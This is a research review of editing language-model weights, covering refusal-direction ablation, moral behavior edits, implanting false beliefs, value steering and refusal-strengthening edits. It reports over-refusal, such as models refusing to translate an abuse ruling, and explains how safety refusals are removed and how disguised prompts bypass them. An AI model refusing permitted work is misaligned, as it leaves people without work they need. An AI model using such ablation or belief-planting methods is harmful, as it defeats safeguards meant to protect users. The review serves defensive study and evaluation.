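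Spreading refusal across more dimensions may not be enough by itself to protect a model. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* reports that refusal appears more distributed in a model trained while its internal states are being disturbed. But when Xie and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model trained this way, removing one direction succeeded 91.0% of the time, only slightly less than the 92.5% for the original model. The concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found also have several dimensions, and refusal can still fail when one is removed.

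### What a defender should measure

A defender should judge whole answers, since a refusal can come after an agreeable opening. Even Young's test could have missed later refusals, because it stopped each answer at 512 tokens, and 65.8% of the edited models' answers not counted as refusals reached that limit.

Searching for stock refusal phrases is a poor substitute for reading the answer. On the first 100 tokens, Young's keyword count matched the judge's refusal rate on average, but for a typical edited model it was 7 points too high or too low. Over full answers, agreement between the two on individual responses also dropped after editing. It was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.40 for the larger edited ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody checked the judge against human readers on these models, so its verdicts are uncertain too. Young recommends having people label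 a sample of the answers on which automatic methods disagree.

An answer that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing part of the refusal signal from a Gemma 2 model reduced formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%, but another 15% of the answers changed the subject or reframed the request, and only the remaining 10% did neither. In Young's larger models, a classifier judged 75.1% of the answers that weren't refusals to be harmful. Harmful answers may also be of little use. Young cites a 2026 study by David and Gervais in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

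The test prompts should come from several sources, since the sign of Gemma's result depended on the source, and neither the defense nor the attack should have used them already. The unedited model should be tested on the same prompts, or a higher starting rate of refusal will look like resistance.

Above all, a defender needs to try several kinds of edit, each more than once. One direction-based edit of the newer Gemma model left it refusing 90.1% of harmful prompts, slightly more than before the edit. The optimization-based edit left it refusing 0.6%, so a developer who tried only the first would have wrongly called the model robust. A full test should also include fine-tuning, which Young's comparison left out, and supplied openings, because DeepRefusal's two ingredients showed that protection against removal doesn't extend to supplied openings. A defense against fine-tuning also needs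 testing against removal. After any fine-tuning, the direction has to be estimated again because, as *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out, the layer and token position where it is found can shift.

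## What the findings mean for deliberate changes to a model's values

A developer may want to change what a finished model treats as right or wrong because the model refuses to translate a court ruling about abuse, as some models did at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, or because it approves of conduct the developer considers wrong. Retraining is slow and can change much else, so an edit that corrected one judgment without changing others would be useful. Researchers have shown that a localized edit can change a model's answer to a moral question. To count as a change in values, the edit would also have to affect the model's judgments in situations the editor never considered, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

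### Editing one moral answer

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, edit moral conduct as if it were a stored fact, an approach they call Behavior Editing. In behavior-as-target editing, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do in it. For example, one edit changes what the model would do as a security guard who sees someone shoplifting. Before the edit, it would stop the shoplifter and call the authorities, and afterward it would blackmail them. In judgment-as-target editing, the subject is an action and the object is the model's verdict on it.

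Huang and colleagues tested malicious and benevolent edits on 1,001 scenarios, ranging from everyday manners to a family asking a doctor to end a dying patient's life. They compared ROME with a restricted form of fine-tuning and with a method that only states the new answer in the prompt. The two methods that change the weights were highly effective for both kinds of edit, while results for the prompt method varied. They chart these results but do not give exact scores. An edit counted as successful if the model gave the new answer in the scenario the editor chose, which corresponds to efficacy in factual editing.

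Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and measured moral accuracy, the share of other scenarios in which the model gives the answer labeled as right. Edits to the weights shifted moral accuracy across whole datasets, whether the target was benevolent or malicious. In the version published at the AI conference AAAI 2026, every chart of this wider shift shows malicious edits. There is much less evidence that one benevolent edit improves a model's conduct elsewhere.

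The shift may also have a simpler explanation than a change of values. The datasets contain about as many acceptable actions as unacceptable ones, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. An edit that made one verdict more likely everywhere could therefore lower moral accuracy substantially. Similarly, an edit with one biased sentence may only have taught a model to stop answering "unknown". Counting errors on acceptable and unacceptable actions separately would show whether the model's values had changed or it had just become more likely to give one verdict.

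The usual checks would not detect the change in either case. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, no edit changed the average score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model by more than 1.2 percentage points. The largest change was a drop from 62.2% to 61.0% on yes-or-no questions after benevolent ROME edits. Before any edit, the model scored 99.6% on one test, a set of math problems. That is surprisingly high for a model of its size, so the test may have been too easy to reveal damage.

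### Rewording the question

An edit to a moral judgment can also spread too little. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) contains more than 1,200 edits that each replace an ordinary judgment with an odd one. One, for example, is meant to make a model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The edits draw on four ethical theories, which judge actions by rules, consequences, character or caring relationships.

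The research dates from 2024, and its main model was GPT-2 XL, which only continues text and has no safety training. The table shows the average percentage of prompts on which the model produced the new judgment.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63 | 16 | 18 |
| LoRA (trains small added matrices) | 100 | 86 | 93 |
| ROME | 100 | 27 | 79 |
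| SERAC (sends related prompts to a second model) | 100 | 75 | 73 |
| IKE (puts examples in the prompt) | 100 | 81 | 57 |

Ripa and Davies computed ROME's key from the last token of the action, so "cheating demonstrates" and "cheating showcases" have nearly the same key. "Bending the rules during an exam" has a different key, so the edit mostly doesn't affect it. Factual edits usually carry over to a subject's other names, but GPT-2 XL apparently links two descriptions of cheating much less closely than two names for the same subject. ROME attached a new word to a phrase but left the model's judgment of the act largely unchanged.

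Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did best because moral reasoning is more distributed across the weights than factual knowledge. The comparison does little to support this, since the choice of key is enough to explain ROME's low score.

Every method scored very well on locality, measured as the change in the expected word's probability on similar prompts where the old judgment should still apply. For ROME, the average change was 0.0004. But GPT-2 XL can continue a sentence in thousands of ways, so the expected word may have had a tiny probability before the edit. If an edit lowered that probability from 0.0005 to 0.0001, the word would be one-fifth as likely, but the change would still be only 0.0004. Ripa and Davies describe their test of locality as limited.

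GPT-2 XL had no safety training, so safety training can't explain why the edits failed to generalize. For the same reason, the perfect scores on the original wording don't show that a safety-trained model would keep the new judgment through a long answer.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

A judgment that survives rewording may still disappear when someone questions it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests for this problem in factual beliefs. It defines belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining.

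One false claim the researchers implanted in a model is that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. To test whether the claim generalizes, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test its robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones, and checked how the classifiers labeled the implanted claim.

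Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama-3.3-70B. AlphaEdit did badly on every kind of test, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph story into single-sentence edits to use it. A persuasive system prompt did better at first. The model applied the claim in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged.

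The most successful method was ordinary training on about 40,000 synthetic documents that all took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained model used most of the claims in its work and defended them in debate. Even 1,200 tokens of critical reflection made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. One of the main reasons the claims generalized so well was that the documents were varied.

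The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic world knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, classifiers could still use the model's internal states to distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements. They failed only on the most plausible falsehoods, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. The difference in internal states does not prove disbelief, because it could also come from the synthetic documents' unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

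Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and they list beliefs about right and wrong as an open question. If values behave similarly, a developer could probably change a minor preference with enough consistent documents, but a value that runs through most of the training data would probably be harder to change, like the law of gravity. The analogy is imperfect because no observation refutes a value the way planetary orbits refute an inverse cube law. They also trained on 80,000 documents, which is very different from a localized edit.

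### Values that move together

A change that does go deep may bring other values with it. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, values form a circle. Neighbors such as achievement and power support each other, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, a study from September, asked whether steering vectors have the same arrangement. They placed 20 values at equal distances, 18 degrees apart, which gives an expected similarity for any two:

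expected similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

Neighboring values should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposite values −1. Abootorabi and colleagues computed a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, and compared the actual similarities with the expected ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the two for the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the actual and expected similarities have the same order.

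| Source of the vectors | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Differences between groups of internal states (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Optimization for the desired answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Both families of methods changed the target value about equally well. Among the other 19 values, vectors built from differences in internal states tended to strengthen those compatible with the target and weaken those opposed to it. Optimized vectors also affected other values, but in ways that had almost no relation to the theory.

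A likely reason is that an average captures what texts expressing a value have in common, including their links to related values. But optimization can settle on any vector that makes the desired answer more likely, as in Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness.

Even the best correlation, 0.51, leaves most of the arrangement unexplained. The 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors, so they aren't independent, and the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty. Some of the overlap could come from the data, because a single argument can express several values. When Abootorabi and colleagues favored examples with only one labeled value, the correlations fell, but the gap between the two families remained.

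The better-behaved methods have predictable effects, but those effects aren't limited to the value a developer targets. Raising self-direction with one of these methods should also lower conformity, whether or not the developer wants that. The effects are less predictable in chat models, the models most developers would want to change.

### Whether a steered value lasts

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (October 2026) tracked steered values through ten-turn conversations. They steered three chat models toward one side of a trade-off between two values, either self-direction and security or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. Another model played the user and pushed toward the same value or the opposing one. After each answer, a linear classifier scored the assistant's internal states for both values, and the difference between the two scores showed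 which value prevailed.

Without any steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction and universalism. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the average score stayed on the side the model already favored in 39 of 48 cases. Simple addition could produce this result even if nothing in the model resists change, because the original leaning remains whenever two opposing pushes roughly cancel. For example, if a model starts at +0.8, the steering subtracts 0.5 and the user adds 0.5, the score is still +0.8.

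Changes within a conversation are more informative. When a system prompt steered Qwen3-14B toward self-direction and the user argued for security, the score was 2.10 after the first answer and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second answer on. The steering still counted as a success when averaged over the conversation. But much of that decline would have happened without the system prompt. From the first answer to the last, the score fell by 1.96 with the system prompt and by 1.18 when the same user talked to an unsteered model.

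Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example. The system prompt and the user both pushed it toward power, and it moved that way for three or four turns. It then drifted back, and by the seventh turn it was closer to universalism than to power. Opposing pressure from the user cannot explain this reversal.

Adding a steering vector at every token led to less reversion than a system prompt did, which fits the idea that an influence fades when the model has to keep reading it from the start of the context. But the vectors could ruin the text. For example, steering Llama-3.1-8B toward security made its answers repetitive and lowered their coherence, as judged by another model, from 92.9 to 28.5 out of 100. The value scores should also be read with some caution, because Liscio and colleagues trained the classifier on separate pieces of text and did not check its scores on conversations against human judgment.

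### Edits that strengthen refusal

Attempts to make a model refuse more have gone better. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reverse the logic of directional ablation. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ

Here r is the refusal direction, α sets the strength of the edit, and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edited matrix adds α(w̄ᵀx)r to the original output, where w̄ᵀx is the average entry of that output. For example, if the original output is (1, 2), α is 0.1 and r is (0.6, 0.8), the average is 1.5 and the edit adds 0.15r, giving (1.09, 2.12). If the average is negative, the edit pushes the output away from refusal, so the formula doesn't guarantee the intended effect on every input.

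The edit increased refusal in all nine safety-trained models tested. The share of harmful questions that Yi-6B refused rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, and the success rate of one set of disguised harmful prompts on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Most scores on general tests changed by less than a point or two, though one fell by 4.4. Needless refusals were rare in the larger models and more common in the smallest. The half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 complied with 98.6% of harmless requests before the edit and 91.4% after it.

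The same researchers edited four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them to ignore safety rules. These models produced little refusal signal to measure, so the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to reject harmful requests, calculated r, edited the weights and then removed the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model refused.

| Dolphin model | Before editing | Edited, r found with the safety prompt | Edited, r found without it |
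|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral, 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Without the safety prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe, so r probably captured some other difference between the two sets of requests. In the best result, the 8-billion-weight model refused every plain harmful question after the edit, but prompts designed to bypass its restrictions still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

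Some edits target only one kind of refusal. In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (February 2026), Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu first estimated which parts of the MLP output matrices contribute most to refusing a given category of request. They trained two copies of the model in which only those parts could change, one to refuse such requests and one to agree to them. They then added the difference between the two copies to the original weights. The edit changes less than 5% of the model.

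The table averages their results over six Llama and Gemma models and compares this edit with the same kind of change not restricted to selected parts. All figures are refusal rates in percent. Before editing, the models refused about 1% of harmless requests.

| Category | Harmful, before | Harmful, restricted edit | Harmless, restricted edit | Harmful, unrestricted edit | Harmless, unrestricted edit |
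|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 35 | 84 | 4 | 83 | 18 |
| Hate | 57 | 83 | 2 | 83 | 11 |
| Health | 12 | 49 | 6 | 58 | 18 |
| Legal | 3 | 33 | 5 | 36 | 9 |
| Sexual | 9 | 63 | 4 | 58 | 14 |

Restricting the edit only slightly reduced refusal of harmful requests, except on health, and avoided most of the needless refusals. The edits usually lowered MMLU scores by about two points or less, but the crime edit lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 6 points. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each edit with only one random seed.

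Edits aimed at one category also changed refusal rates in others. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit raised Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for legal-advice requests from 20% to 80%, although the legal-advice set seems to contain only about 20 prompts. The hate edit lowered the same model's refusal rate for requests about crime from 75.6% to 69.4%.

Editing parts of the model other than the selected ones could also produce refusals. When Kasliwal and colleagues edited the parts with the lowest scores, Gemma-3-4B still refused 82% to 91% of the harmful requests, but in four of the five categories it also refused 13% to 38% of harmless ones. For this model, choosing the right parts mattered more for avoiding refusals of harmless requests than for producing refusals of harmful ones.

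### Agreement or a shared signal

These edits push in the same direction as safety training, whereas the backdoor edits that led to fallback pushed against it. Several results nonetheless count against the explanation that whether an edit succeeds depends on whether it agrees with the model's dispositions.

Removing the refusal direction stops models from refusing harmful requests, even though this goes against their safety training. Adding it makes models refuse harmless requests, which also goes against their training. The Dolphin models had most recently been trained to comply with everything, but an edit still made them refuse. In all three cases, the change acts on a signal that many parts of the model write and later parts read, and it works whether or not the result agrees with the training.

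The circuit-limited edits also suggest that success does not depend on agreement with an existing disposition. How often a model already refuses a category of request is a poor guide to how well the edit will work. Before editing, the models refused sexual requests less often than health requests (9% against 12%), but afterward they refused sexual requests more often (63% against 49%). Kasliwal and colleagues report weaker results for health and legal advice, which they attribute to less distinct representations in the original models. How distinctly a model represents a category may be a better guide, though nobody measured that separately.

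Liscio and colleagues also tested a value outside safety. Using a fixed vector to steer both Llama models further toward universalism damaged their text, even though both already leaned that way. The coherence of Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 24.

Earlier training probably does help in another way, by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when its signal is above 0, and a disguised harmful request produces −0.5 while a harmless one produces −4. An edit that adds 1 to the signal makes the model refuse the harmful request and still answer the harmless one. If the model separated them poorly and the harmless request produced −0.8, the same edit would make it refuse both. This would explain why strengthening refusal does so little harm in most safety-trained models, and why it does more in the smallest ones.

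A value without such a signal would be harder to edit. Refusal has a recognizable output, and safety training includes thousands of consistent examples of it. Nobody trains a chat model this way to weigh privacy against openness, so there may be no single direction that later layers use as a decision about that tradeoff. Researchers could test this explanation by training a model on a new value until it has a strong shared signal, then editing that signal by the same amount in both directions. Strengthening the value should be much easier than weakening it if agreement matters, but about equally easy if the signal is what matters.

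### Corrections and attacks look the same

Models do distinguish between good and bad changes in one setting. When Huang and colleagues tried to change the behavior of proprietary models through the prompt alone, benevolent instructions worked much better than malicious ones, and newer models resisted the malicious ones more than older ones did. A model can process the content of a prompt before answering, but a weight edit changes the processing itself, and the edited weights contain no record of who changed them or why.

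Even with prompts, an instruction in effect counts as malicious if it conflicts with the values the model already has. That works well as long as those values are right. If the developer has made a mistake and a value needs correcting, the correction conflicts with the model's training just as an attack would.

Defenses that make a model harder to edit have the same problem, because they preserve whatever the model learned, including its needless refusals and any mistaken moral judgments. Removing the refusal direction worked for the Swiss court, but a model trained to keep refusing without that direction would probably have resisted the court staff's edit as well as an attacker's.

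Unlike an attacker, the developer usually has the training data and earlier versions of the model, so it can correct the examples and repeat the later stages of training without overcoming the finished model's resistance to change. This is slower and more expensive than an edit, which is why the developer wanted an edit. Those who only download the weights, such as a court or a hospital, can't retrain the model this way. For them, any added protection against malicious edits is likely to make legitimate corrections harder too.
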